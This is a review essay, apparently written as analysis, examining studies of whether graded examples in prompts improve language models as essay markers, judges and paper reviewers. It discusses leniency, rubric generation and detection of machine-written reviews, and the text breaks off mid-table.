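The study used 12 written questions from middle-school science, mostly physics. Experts wrote two rubrics, or marking standards, for each question. A holistic rubric describes levels of overall quality, such as "Beginning", "Developing" and "Proficient". An analytic rubric lists separate rules, for example that an answer must describe water particles as moving faster when the water is hot. The study tested Mixtral, an open model with 47 billion weights.

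Wu and colleagues had Mixtral write an analytic rubric for each question. The basic prompt contained the question and the human analytic rubrics for the other 11 questions, to show what such a rubric looks like. The researchers then added either the question's holistic rubric or up to five student answers with their human grades. They compared Mixtral's rules with the human ones using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of Mixtral's rules that match a human rule) with recall (the share of human rules that Mixtral's rules cover). Mixtral then used each set of rules to grade 100 student answers per question.

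| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Grading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, shown 11 other rubrics | 2.50 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.664 | 49.41% |
| The same, plus graded answers | 3.33 | 0.326 | 0.528 | 0.350 | 48.41% |
| The same, plus the holistic rubric | 2.75 | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.752 | 54.58% |
| Human experts | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.41% |
| No rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.83% |

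Adding graded answers nearly halved the match between the generated rules and the human ones. Wu and colleagues read the failed rules for nine of the questions and found that most left out the reasoning a good answer needs. For a question about how heating water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules, Mixtral wrote this rule after seeing graded answers: "The model shows the kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating." ("The model" here is the student's own model of what happens to the water.) A student could satisfy this rule by using the right words, without explaining that heating makes the molecules move faster. Without the graded answers, Mixtral's rules for the same question matched the human ones.

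Wu and colleagues conclude that graded answers encourage a model to look for shortcuts and do not help it understand the question.

### Whether the rules show how the model marks

The grading results give that conclusion little support. F1 fell by almost half, but accuracy fell by only one percentage point, or 12 of the 1,200 answers. Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between F1 and accuracy, but it covers only six set-ups, and in two of them F1 was 0 or 1 by definition. Even with the human experts' rules, accuracy reached only 50.41%. Guessing would have achieved between a third and a half, because each question had two or three possible grades and the test answers were spread evenly over them. Mixtral evidently struggled mainly with applying rules, so better rules could not have helped it much.

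Also, the prompt included the graded answers only when Mixtral wrote the rules, not when it graded. The study therefore doesn't test the most common way of using graded examples, which is to include them in the prompt when the model marks.

The keyword rules could have other explanations. The graded answers came without comments, so Mixtral had to infer why one was "Proficient" and another "Beginning". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that good answers to a question about heat usually mention kinetic energy, so a handful of grades may fit "mentions kinetic energy" as well as they fit the experts' rule. When Si and colleagues used examples that fitted two rules, attaching a reason to each example helped a model follow the less obvious rule. A teacher's comments might do the same here.

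The method of matching rules also affects the scores. A smaller language model rated how similar two rules were in meaning, from 0 to 1. One of Mixtral's rules counted as correct if it reached 0.5 with any human rule, while a human rule counted as covered only at 0.6. This method rejected some sound rules. For a question about a ball, the human rule described air particles moving faster in the heat, and Mixtral's described them moving slower in the cold. Wu and colleagues regard the two as scientifically equivalent, but the method counted them as a mismatch. F1 also fell partly because Mixtral wrote more rules after it saw graded answers, which lowers precision. Recall fell less, from 0.681 to 0.528.

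Finally, the rules a model writes may not be the ones it uses to grade. It could write a list of keywords and still grade on the quality of the reasoning, or do the opposite. The study is good evidence that Mixtral summarised a few uncommented grades superficially, but weak evidence that graded examples make a model a worse marker.

The holistic rubric did better on both measures. Adding it raised accuracy by about five points, to more than Mixtral achieved with the experts' own rules. Wu and colleagues suspect that Mixtral follows rules more easily when they are written in its own style. The advantage is uncertain, because the rise in F1 from 0.664 to 0.752 was not statistically significant and accuracy varied by about ten points from question to question. Still, a few sentences describing the levels of quality helped at least as much as five graded answers did.

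### Examples in the marking prompt

In *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) put graded examples in the marking prompt. They collected 154 questions from computer science exams at a German university, had language models answer them, and asked the lecturers to grade the answers. Three models then graded the same answers: Mixtral, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, and GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Each prompt had zero, one or two examples, taken from the same question, another question in the same exam, or a different exam. Half of the prompts also included a reference answer, the lecturer's own correct solution.

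The main measure was Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks but, like rank correlation, ignores a constant shift. Dinh and colleagues also report the typical error in exam points (the root mean squared error), which reflects such a shift. Comparing the two helps to show whether a model misjudges which answers are better or marks on a different scale. The table covers questions without images, with examples taken from the same question. Each cell gives the correlation, then the error.

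| Grader | Reference answer | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | No | 0.232; 3.25 | 0.352; 2.68 | 0.395; 2.69 |
| Mixtral | Yes | 0.311; 2.96 | 0.395; 2.54 | 0.398; 2.51 |
| Llama 3 | No | 0.452; 2.66 | 0.573; 1.89 | 0.598; 1.88 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | 0.603; 2.09 | 0.672; 1.45 | 0.644; 1.92 |
| GPT-4V | No | 0.607; 1.56 | 0.605; 1.34 | 0.672; 1.25 |
| GPT-4V | Yes | 0.696; 1.20 | 0.653; 1.49 | 0.717; 1.36 |

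When Llama 3 had no reference answer, examples improved its correlation by 0.12 to 0.15. It gave full marks to about a fifth of the answers with or without examples, so a change in generosity doesn't explain the improvement. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that graded examples can help a model tell better answers from worse ones.

Mixtral's gain is harder to interpret. Without examples or a reference answer, it gave full marks to 67% of the answers, and one example lowered this to 46%. A grader that gives most answers full marks hardly distinguishes between them, so its correlation can rise just because it starts to use more of the scale. With one example and no reference answer, GPT-4V's error fell from 1.56 to 1.34 points while its correlation stayed the same, so only its use of the scale improved.

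Examples helped less often when a reference answer was present. Across all three sources of examples, they raised the correlation in 17 of 18 results without a reference answer, but in only 9 of 18 with one. When a reference answer was present, examples from the same question helped in five of six cases, and examples from other questions in four of twelve. For Llama 3 and GPT-4V, the reference answer alone helped about as much as the best set of examples. Much of the examples' benefit may therefore have come from showing what a correct answer looks like, which a lecturer can do more directly.

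The models sometimes copied the example's grade. When the prompt had one example from the same question and no reference answer, Mixtral and GPT-4V gave the new answer the example's grade 25% of the time, and Llama 3 did so 13% of the time. Some of these grades were no doubt correct, since two answers to one question can earn the same mark, but Llama 3 graded the same answers and repeated the example's grade about half as often. Dinh and colleagues suggest that the repeated question text prompts the copying, which fits the earlier finding that models copy labels from examples that resemble the new input. The models copied less when the prompt included a second example or a reference answer.

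The paper's best-known result is a correlation of 0.948 between GPT-4V's marks and the lecturers'. That correlation is for whole exams, where errors on single questions partly cancel out, and GPT-4V was given one graded example from a different exam. With no examples the correlation was 0.938, so the graded example made very little difference.

### Examples that may help as noise

A rise in correlation does not always mean that a model has learned from the examples, even if its ranking has really improved. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026), in *Can small and reasoning large language models score journal articles*, had language models rate 2,780 medical, health and life science articles on the 1-to-4 scale that British universities use for research quality. The models read the official assessment guidelines and each article's title and abstract. The few-shot prompts added four articles from the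 same field, one at each level, with their scores. Each model scored every article five times, and the researchers averaged the five scores.

The official scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Thelwall and Mohammadi used two substitutes, the average score of the department that submitted the article and Thelwall's own score for it. The four examples raised the rank correlation in 6 of the 10 cases, or 9 of 10 when measured against the departmental averages. Thelwall and Mohammadi call this weak evidence in favour of examples.

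The examples affected the models' use of the scale less than one might expect. Every few-shot prompt included an article that scored 1 and another that scored 2, but no model gave any article a 1, and average scores did not generally fall. One article at each level shows the range of the scale but not how often each score should occur.

Thelwall and Mohammadi suspect that the ranking improved because the prompts varied. They had selected two articles for each level in each field and chose between them at random on every run, so a model usually saw a different combination each time. Suppose a model given the same prompt five times scores two articles 3 every time. Both average 3.0, so they tie. With varied prompts, the better article might get a 4 in two runs and average 3.4, while the weaker one stays at 3.0. The ranking improves because the model was already closer to giving one article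 a 4, and varying the prompt made this show in the average. Any harmless change to the prompt might have done the same. The few-shot prompts did produce a wider range of scores for each article, which supports this explanation.

All five models whose reports Thelwall and Mohammadi compared also changed their writing style when given examples, whether or not their rankings improved. Qwen 3 often explicitly compared the new article with the examples. Gemma 3 never seemed to mention the examples, but the share of its reports containing the word "evaluation" fell from 98% without them to 49% with them. Llama 4 Scout used "internationally" in 61% of its reports without examples, because it spelled out scores in phrases like "Internationally Excellent", but in only 0.4% of its reports with them. The examples gave each score without those words, so Llama 4 Scout may have imitated their format. It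 also misread some prompts and scored all five articles in them.

### Yes-or-no judgements

In some marking tasks, the marker decides only whether a piece of writing has a certain feature. The scale is then a threshold for how much evidence the marker needs before answering yes. In *Criteria for Demonstration Examples for LLM Assessment of Science Essays*, Sheikhi Karizaki, Li and Passonneau studied essays in which middle-school pupils had to explain six ideas about energy, for example that a heavier roller-coaster cart has more energy. The prompt stated one idea, and the model had to decide whether an essay contained it.

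GPT-4o was right 75.6% of the time with no examples. Its accuracy rose to 86.1% when the prompt included two essays that contained the idea and one that didn't. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 3 model improved by 6 to 10 points. GPT-4o's gain is among the largest in any of these studies. On 60 new essays, its accuracy was 85.8%, about ten points higher than that of two programs built for the purpose.

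The paper does not list the kinds of error, but they can be worked out from its accuracy and F1 figures, assuming F1 is the average of the scores for the "present" and "absent" answers.

| GPT-4o's judgements | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas correctly found, out of 237 present | 236 | 223 |
| Gaps correctly noticed, out of 123 absent | 36 | 87 |
| Accuracy | 75.6% | 86.1% |

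Without examples, GPT-4o marked nearly every idea as "present". With examples it was stricter, so it identified many more missing ideas but also overlooked 14 that were present, compared with one without examples.

A standard measure from psychology, d′ ("d prime"), separates strictness from discrimination. It assumes that the marker has an impression of how strongly each essay expresses the idea and answers "present" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions form one bell curve for essays with the idea and another for essays without it, and d′ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

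d′ = z(share of present ideas found) − z(share of absent ideas wrongly found).

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves d′ the same. With no examples, d′ = z(236/237) − z(87/123) ≈ 2.63 − 0.55, or about 2.1. With three examples, d′ = z(223/237) − z(36/123) ≈ 1.56 + 0.55, also about 2.1. On this measure, the whole ten-point gain came from a stricter threshold. The estimate for no examples is rough because it depends on a single overlooked idea, so the examples may have improved discrimination a little.

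A comparison of 60 sets of examples fits this interpretation. The researchers made some of the essays without the idea by removing only the relevant sentence from model essays. Others were ordinary student essays that lacked several ideas. The edited essays should show more clearly what the idea consists of, because nothing else is missing from them, but the two kinds worked equally well. Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues also suggest that two positive examples and one negative worked best because ideas were present about twice as often as absent in the essays themselves. If so, the model learned from the examples how often to answer yes.

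The gains in Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, are harder to classify. Seven open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters had to identify "lazy thinking", such as an unsupported complaint that the results are not novel, in 50 excerpts from peer reviews. One labelled example raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma at detecting whether an excerpt showed lazy thinking from 55.6% to 75.6%. When the models had to name the type of fault, their gains ranged from about 1 to 13 percentage points, but each excerpt accounts for two points.

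Adding a second or third example did not help, and a fixed, randomly chosen example worked better than ones selected to resemble the excerpt. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that the models were learning the format of the task, not how to do it. Format can't be the whole explanation, because the gains were about as large when GPT-3.5 checked only whether an answer had the right meaning. On the yes-or-no question, the examples may also have changed the models' threshold for answering yes, which overall accuracy can't rule out. Fine-tuning on several hundred labelled excerpts, mixed with general training material, helped much more, raising the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen at naming the fault from 31.1% to 59.4%.

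### Criteria that examples did not convey

Examples can also leave agreement with human markers almost unchanged. In *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged feedback that language models had written on programming and other computer science assignments. The experts used 16 criteria in three groups: content quality (for instance, whether the feedback is specific), educational usefulness, and hallucinations, meaning claims that are false or contradict the student's work. Four OpenAI models then judged the same feedback, using either a rubric alone or a rubric and labelled examples with explanations.

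Agreement is given as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.

| Reviewer | Overall | Content quality | Usefulness | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, rubric only (average) | 0.604 | 0.027 | 0.485 | 0.217 |
| Four models, rubric and examples (average) | 0.603 | 0.017 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 100 sets of scores | 0.686 | 0.315 | 0.457 | 0.362 |
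| Human experts (average) | 0.655 | 0.485 | 0.464 | 0.704 |

On content quality, the models agreed with the experts no more than chance would predict, and the examples did not change this. The experts agreed with one another on those criteria far from perfectly, but well enough to show that there was something to learn. These examples had explanations, unlike the graded answers in Wu and colleagues' study, so the lack of explanations is not the only obstacle.

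Hallucinations were the exception, at least for o3-pro, the strongest reasoning model in the comparison, whose kappa rose from 0.308 to 0.430 with examples. Since kappa corrects for how often each label occurs, o3-pro seems to have become somewhat better at telling hallucinated feedback from other feedback, although its accuracy rose only from 83.7% to 86.0%. Whether feedback contradicts a student's work is a question of fact. The examples may have clarified what counts as a contradiction, which o3-pro could then look for with skills it already had.

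Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 100 sets of scores without explanations brought its content-quality scores closer to the experts' than any prompt did. The experts' scores therefore contained a usable pattern that the prompts did not convey. Part of that pattern could be the experts' habits in using the scale.

### Leniency and agreement

A model's leniency as a judge can change a lot while its accuracy stays the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested prompts for ten recent models used as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, the models decided whether each of 600 answers to very difficult questions was correct, given the verified solution. The base prompt stated the task briefly. A longer one added instructions and four examples, and the longest added marking principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

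The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, with almost no difference between prompts. But wrong answers that they passed made up 81.3% of their errors with the base prompt, compared with 52.4% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge marking 600 answers makes 21 errors. With the base prompt, it would pass about 17 wrong answers and fail 4 right ones. With the longest, it would pass about 11 wrong answers and fail 10 right ones. The prompts differed in several ways at once, so we can't attribute the change to the examples alone.

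On a second task, rating how toxic a sentence is, longer prompts did bring the judges closer to human ratings. Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.910 to 0.941. Most of that improvement came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which the models tended to rate toxicity too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models took 0 to mean "neutral", when it was only the midpoint. The longer prompts clarified what the numbers meant, so the improvement was in how the models used the scale. On sentiment ratings, where the judges had no such trouble, agreement stayed at 0.96 whatever the prompt.

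Agreement with human annotators can therefore rise because a judge has copied their leniency. The reason is easiest to see in the average squared gap between the judge's scores and the annotators', which splits into three parts:

average squared gap = (difference in average)² + (difference in spread)² + 2 × (judge's spread) × (annotators' spread) × (1 − r).

Spread is the standard deviation, and r is Pearson's correlation. The first part measures leniency, the second measures how widely each side uses the scale, and only the third depends on whether the judge can tell better items from worse.

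Suppose generous annotators rate chatbot replies on a scale of 1 to 5, and their scores have an average of 4.5 and a spread of 0.5. A judge's scores start with an average of 3, a spread of 1, and a poor correlation of 0.3 with the annotators' scores.

| Judge | Leniency part | Spread part | Discrimination part | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 3.20 |
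| With the annotators' average | 0 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| With their average and spread | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gives 4.5 to every reply | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A judge can infer the average and spread of the annotators' marks from a few marked examples. Matching them removes almost nine tenths of the gap without changing the judge's ability to rank replies. A judge that gives every reply 4.5 reduces the gap even further.

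Qian and colleagues' experiments produced a result close to the last row. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4.1 on 45 pieces of feedback with explanations. On content quality it reached 67.5% accuracy, better than any of the prompted models, but its kappa was exactly 0. A reviewer who gave the same rating every time would get the same accuracy and F1.

Kappa and α detect a judge of that kind but, like QWK, they still rise when a harsh judge merely gives higher scores. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. They fitted small open models to human ratings of 9,615 replies from a shop's chatbot. They left the models' weights unchanged and trained a short string of numerical vectors, placed before the text in the model's input, instead of putting written examples in the prompt.

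Training raised agreement in all 12 combinations of four models and three criteria. For the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, α on toxicity rose from −0.754 to 0.735. It started so low because the model gave mostly 1s and 2s, while the annotators gave mostly 4s and 5s, with 5 meaning harmless. Scores drawn at random in the annotators' proportions would give an α of about 0, so only the gain above 0 requires the model to tell toxic replies from harmless ones. The model may have had some of that ability before training, hidden by its tendency to give low scores.

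There is direct evidence of this for Llama 3.1 8B. Its α on toxicity was −0.539 with a short rubric, partly because it applied the scale in reverse. Reversing its scores raised α to 0.391. Replacing the short rubric with the written guidelines the annotators had used raised α to 0.644, with no training and no graded examples.

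## Studies of written reviews, tone and sentiment

A model that gives an essay a 2 may have found serious faults or may simply mark harshly. A written comment shows more than the grade, because a reader can compare its tone and its criticisms with the teacher's separately. Suppose the harsh teacher writes "Weak. No evidence for the main claim." One model writes "Weak. No clear structure." Another writes "An engaging essay that would be stronger with a source behind its central argument." The first model matches the teacher's tone, and half of its words occur in the teacher's comment, but it makes a different criticism. The second model makes the teacher's criticism without using any of the teacher's words.

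Researchers measure different aspects of written reviews:

- Similarity is how closely a review resembles a human one. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases. Cosine similarity compares lists of numbers that represent what each text is about, and is 1 when they point in the same direction.
- Sentiment and framing are usually the shares of sentences that praise, criticise, or present the work in a certain way, such as "world-leading".
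- Coverage is the share of a human reviewer's points that the model also makes. If the human names four weaknesses and the model mentions one of them, coverage is 0.25, however many other weaknesses it lists.
- Fault detection is the share of known errors that a review mentions.

To find out what models learn from example reviews, an experiment would have to vary the reviews' tone and judgement independently, for instance by pairing curt comments with generous verdicts. No published study seems to have done this. Several come close, but each either lets tone and judgement vary together in the examples or measures only one of them in the output.

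### Past reviews in the prompt

In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025), models predicted a user's rating of a new item better when the prompt included the user's written reviews as well as their past ratings and item descriptions. The reviews contained the user's reasons as well as their tone, and either could have helped. The models returned only a number, so there was no written judgement to examine.

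*Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) fine-tuned a model to infer a reviewer's preferences from past reviews in the prompt. The test reviewers did not appear in the training data, so the model could not rely on memorised preferences. This kind of training aims to teach a model to infer a standard from examples, so the study doesn't show that a model without such training can already do so.

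Other researchers ask only for style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), they give a model Amazon reviews by one person and ask for a new review with the same sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone. The prompt doesn't mention what the person values in a product, so a model could follow the instructions perfectly and still praise something the person would have hated.

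Models don't always reproduce even the style of their examples. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models imitated ordinary authors from five samples of their writing. An automatic check classified the imitations as the author's own in 96% of cases for news articles and 95% for emails, but only 68% for Reddit posts and 19% for blogs. So when a model fails to learn a teacher's standard, it may also have failed to learn the teacher's style.

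*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The models read the abstract of a published paper on organ transplants and guessed which quarter of the field's rankings its journal fell in. They did not write reviews, despite the paper's title. The few-shot prompt added an example paper and response. The comparison used Llama 3.3 on 80 papers at four temperatures (settings for how random the model's output is).

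| Temperature | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 1.0 | 27.5% | 25.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. The example never helped, but with 80 papers most of these differences are within the range of chance. With either prompt, the model placed no papers from the lower two quarters correctly, so the example did not correct its use of the scale. A journal's rank is also a poor measure of the quality of one paper. The result is weak evidence against examples and no evidence either way about written criticism.

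### Making machine reviews more like human ones

*PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared full human and model reviews of 2,400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences. The model reviews came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used "theoretical" more than any other term on the researchers' list, while human reviewers wrote most about methods and results. "Baseline" and "algorithm" were among the 15 most common terms only in the human reviews. The models also tended to give rejected papers higher scores than humans did.

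Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt to make the reviews more human. The revised prompt asked for a fixed structure, concrete comparisons, references to particular equations or figures, and a human manner, including phrases such as "I might be missing…" and a remark in parentheses. Further versions added typical reviewing terms and two sample sentences in a human reviewer's style. Another version added five retrieved human reviews of other papers. This came closest to providing worked examples, but the reviews were not paired with their papers, so they showed how reviewers write but not how they got from the paper to the criticism.

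The table shows cosine similarity to human reviews.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Revised prompt | Revised, with terms and sample sentences | Ordinary, with retrieved reviews | All additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.379 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.645 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.431 | 0.688 | 0.641 | 0.470 | 0.630 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.407 | 0.562 | 0.620 | 0.379 | 0.641 |

The revised prompt raised similarity for all three models. ROUGE rose too, while BLEU, which requires longer runs of matching words, stayed below 0.05. The sample sentences made little difference. Adding them to the version with reviewing terms changed cosine similarity by less than 0.03 for each model, raising it for two and lowering it for one.

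Adding more retrieved reviews to the prompt doesn't reliably make a model's reviews more similar to human ones. In a separate test on 40 papers, GPT-4o's similarity score rose from 0.426 with one retrieved review to 0.594 with seven, while Claude's fell from 0.617 to 0.462.

Chen and colleagues did not test the reviews on papers with known errors, so it is unknown whether the reviews found more faults. They did measure three related qualities: specificity (the number of references to the paper's content), actionability (whether authors could carry out the suggestions) and faithfulness (whether evidence supports the review's claims). They also split the revised prompt into two to separate structure from style.

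| Prompt | Specificity | Actionability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.0 | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| Revised | 41.8 | 7.4 | 0.52 |
| Style instructions only | 7.2 | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| Structure instructions only | 47.4 | 7.6 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, with retrieved reviews | 35.0 | 8.0 | 0.59 |

Telling the model to sound human halved the specificity of its reviews, so a more human style did not bring closer attention to the paper being reviewed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the structure. But the structure prompt required every weakness to cite a section, figure, equation or similar detail, and the specificity measure counts such references. Much of the rise therefore shows only that the model followed the instruction. The style-only reviews probably scored highest on faithfulness because vague remarks are hard to get wrong.

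The last row shows the most favourable result for examples. Adding human reviews to the ordinary prompt more than doubled specificity and doubled actionability, with no loss of faithfulness. The model may have picked up the habit of pointing to particular parts of a paper. But when Chen and colleagues added retrieved reviews to the revised prompt, specificity fell from 41.8 to 19.2.

A check of individual claims showed a smaller benefit. With the ordinary prompt, evidence did not support 20.8% of the claims in the models' reviews. Retrieved reviews lowered this to 18.3%, but the share of claims that nobody could verify rose from 31.1% to 35.1%. The revised prompt did better, with 17.4% unsupported and 19.8% unverifiable. These figures measure only the accuracy of the claims a review makes, so a review could be entirely accurate and still miss an error that invalidates the paper.

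Human raters, who did not know who or what had written each review, gave the human reviews an average of 7.1 out of 10 for how useful they seemed. Reviews from the revised prompt averaged 6.7, those from the prompt with retrieved human reviews averaged 5.9, and those from the ordinary prompt averaged 5.4. Revising the prompt therefore improved the ratings more than adding human examples did.

### The source of the ideas and the source of the wording

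Chen and colleagues also treated it as progress when detectors of machine-written text caught fewer of the reviews. For DeepSeek V3, the revised prompt lowered one detector's score from 0.878 to 0.514. However, in *PeerPrism*, Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues use a collection of 20,690 reviews to show that a review can become harder to detect without any change in its criticisms.

They started with 674 human reviews of 160 papers and had six models produce new versions. In some, the model only reworded the human review. In others, a model extracted the reviewer's main points, and a fresh copy of the model wrote a review from those points without seeing the original wording. In both kinds of review, the ideas are mainly human and the wording is the model's. The models also reviewed the papers from scratch, so both the ideas and the wording were their own.

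| Kind of review | Reading ease | First-person pronouns per review | Questions per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 37.8 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Reworded by a model | 17.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Written by a model from human points | 15.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Entirely by a model | 14.0 | 0.4 | 3.7 |

A review that a model writes from a human reviewer's points has almost the same reading-ease score (higher means simpler prose) as one the model writes unaided. Its content still comes from the human reviewer. Across all the transformed versions, average cosine similarity to the original review was 0.92, compared with 0.83 between two humans' reviews of the same paper.

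Two of the detectors, Anchor and Fast-DetectGPT, were each right about 90% of the time when a review was written entirely by a human or entirely by a model. When models wrote reviews from human points, Anchor classified 96% of them as human, while Fast-DetectGPT classified 91% as machine-written. Anchor compares a review with ones that a model has written about the same paper, so it responds partly to the points made. Fast-DetectGPT measures how predictable the words are. Most of the detectors in *PeerCheck* also rely on predictable wording, so lower detection rates there are evidence of a change in style, not in judgement.

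Cosine similarity can also easily fail to show whether two reviewers agree about what is wrong with a paper, because most of the similarity apparently comes from the shared subject. Sadeghian and colleagues found a similarity of 0.82 between human reviews and the papers themselves, almost the same as between two human reviews of one paper.

### Resembling human reviewers and finding faults

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) measured fault detection directly by planting errors in 257 conference papers. A model mapped each paper's claims and evidence, then rewrote a passage to contradict the rest. This produced 1,164 altered papers, with errors ranging from contradictions of the main claim to minor details. Another model checked whether each review had identified the planted error.

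Their own reviewing system outlines a paper, takes detailed notes, and then writes a review. With four reviews per paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions of a main claim, about four times as many as the best of three existing systems. One of those three, the AI Reviewer, has example reviews in its prompt. But the existing systems used OpenAI's GPT models and the new one used Claude, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the examples. Switching one of the existing systems to Claude also improved its results considerably.

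Teo and colleagues also tested the four systems on real papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors. Separately, they measured how closely the topics of each system's comments matched the topics human reviewers raised. A distance of 0 in the table would mean the same mix of topics.

| System | Distance from human topics | Share of withdrawn papers in which it raised a similar problem |
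|---|---|---|
| LLM-Review | 0.121 | 5.2% |
| AgentReview | 0.178 | 18.5% |
| Teo and colleagues' system | 0.240 | 26.1% |
| AI Reviewer | 0.266 | 13.7% |

The system whose comments were most like human ones in topic found the fewest errors. This shows that a prompt can make reviews more human without making them better at finding errors. The comparison covered only four systems, with different underlying models, so it doesn't show that resemblance makes a reviewer worse. Human reviewers also spend much of their effort on clarity and novelty, so a system that concentrates on whether the results are valid will look less human.

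*PRAIB* (2026), by Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, is the largest comparison of styles and criticisms. It compares human reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with 11,000 reviews by five models. None of the prompts contained examples, so the results show what the models do without them. To measure coverage, one model split each review into individual points, and another checked which of the human points also appeared in the machine review. The last column gives Krippendorff's α for agreement with human ratings of ICLR papers.

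| Reviewer | Reading ease | Weaknesses per review | Coverage of human weaknesses | Agreement on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 39.1 | 5.6 | – | 0.34 |
| OpenReviewer | 38.3 | 6.3 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.1 | 6.9 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0 | 7.1 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.7 | 4.3 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

OpenReviewer is a small Llama model trained specifically to write paper reviews. Its prose is almost as readable as that of human reviews, and its ratings agree with human ratings nearly as well as human reviewers' ratings agree with each other. But it covered fewer of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified than Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model of about the same size whose prose is much less human-like. Its training seems to have taught it the style and rating scale of reviews better than how to find faults.

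GPT-5 had a high coverage of 0.93, but it listed nearly twice as many weaknesses as the humans did. A long list doesn't lower coverage, and Żurawicki and colleagues don't report how many of the extra points were valid. On average, the five models covered 0.89 of the strengths that humans named and 0.79 of the weaknesses.

They also compared two prompts that described the same task in different words. GPT-5's ratings of ICLR papers were fairly consistent between the two, with an α of 0.76. For all the other models, α was near zero or negative, so the wording of the prompt affected their ratings more than the paper being rated did. This makes it harder to test examples by comparing ratings before and after adding them, because adding almost anything to the prompt might have changed these models' ratings.

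Older models had clearer trouble with criticism. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) counted the distinct concepts in reviews of 1,683 papers. GPT-4o wrote a section on weaknesses for every paper, but mentioned 59% fewer concepts in those sections than human reviewers did. Human reviews contained 50% more concepts for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's contained only 5.7% more.

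More recent models are better at telling good papers from bad, but their reasons still differ from those of human reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three current models could separate papers by broad outcome but stressed different weaknesses than the human reviewers did. A paper's style can also affect its score. In an experiment in *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a language model rewrote papers, and AI reviewers could give the new versions significantly higher scores although the scientific results had not changed.

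### Supplying the human score

If examples make a model stricter, its reviews might become more critical simply to match a lower score. Preiss and Yang (2026) tested part of this in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* by putting the score in the prompt. They used 98 health research papers that specialists at a British university had reviewed and scored from 1 to 4. Two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Falcon 3 reviewed each paper with and without the rounded average of the specialists' scores. This comparison shows what happens to a review when only the expected verdict changes, although a supplied score differs from a worked example because it includes no other paper and no reasons.

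Accuracy, here exact agreement with the human score, rose by 6 to about 20 percentage points across all seven combinations of model and prompt. For the biggest model, with 405 billion weights, it rose from 63.9% to 84.4%.

To check for simple copying, Preiss and Yang also gave the model every paper with each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. The model's final score matched the supplied one in only 31.89% of these trials. A model that ignored the supplied score would match it 25% of the time, because one of the four would agree with its own. So the supplied scores had a fairly weak effect overall. The effect was probably stronger for believable scores, since most of the papers deserved about a 3 and a model may be unlikely to give such a paper a 1, even when that score is supplied.

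The rise in accuracy still doesn't show better judgement, because when the supplied score is the human score, a model that copies it is counted as correct. The 405-billion-weight model was initially wrong on 36% of the papers. If it had adopted the supplied score for 57% of those and changed nothing else, its accuracy would have risen by the 20 points observed.

The smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion weights, scored each paper under three settings with the main prompt, for a total of 294 scores.

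| Score without help | Number | Right once the human score was supplied | Wrong once the human score was supplied |
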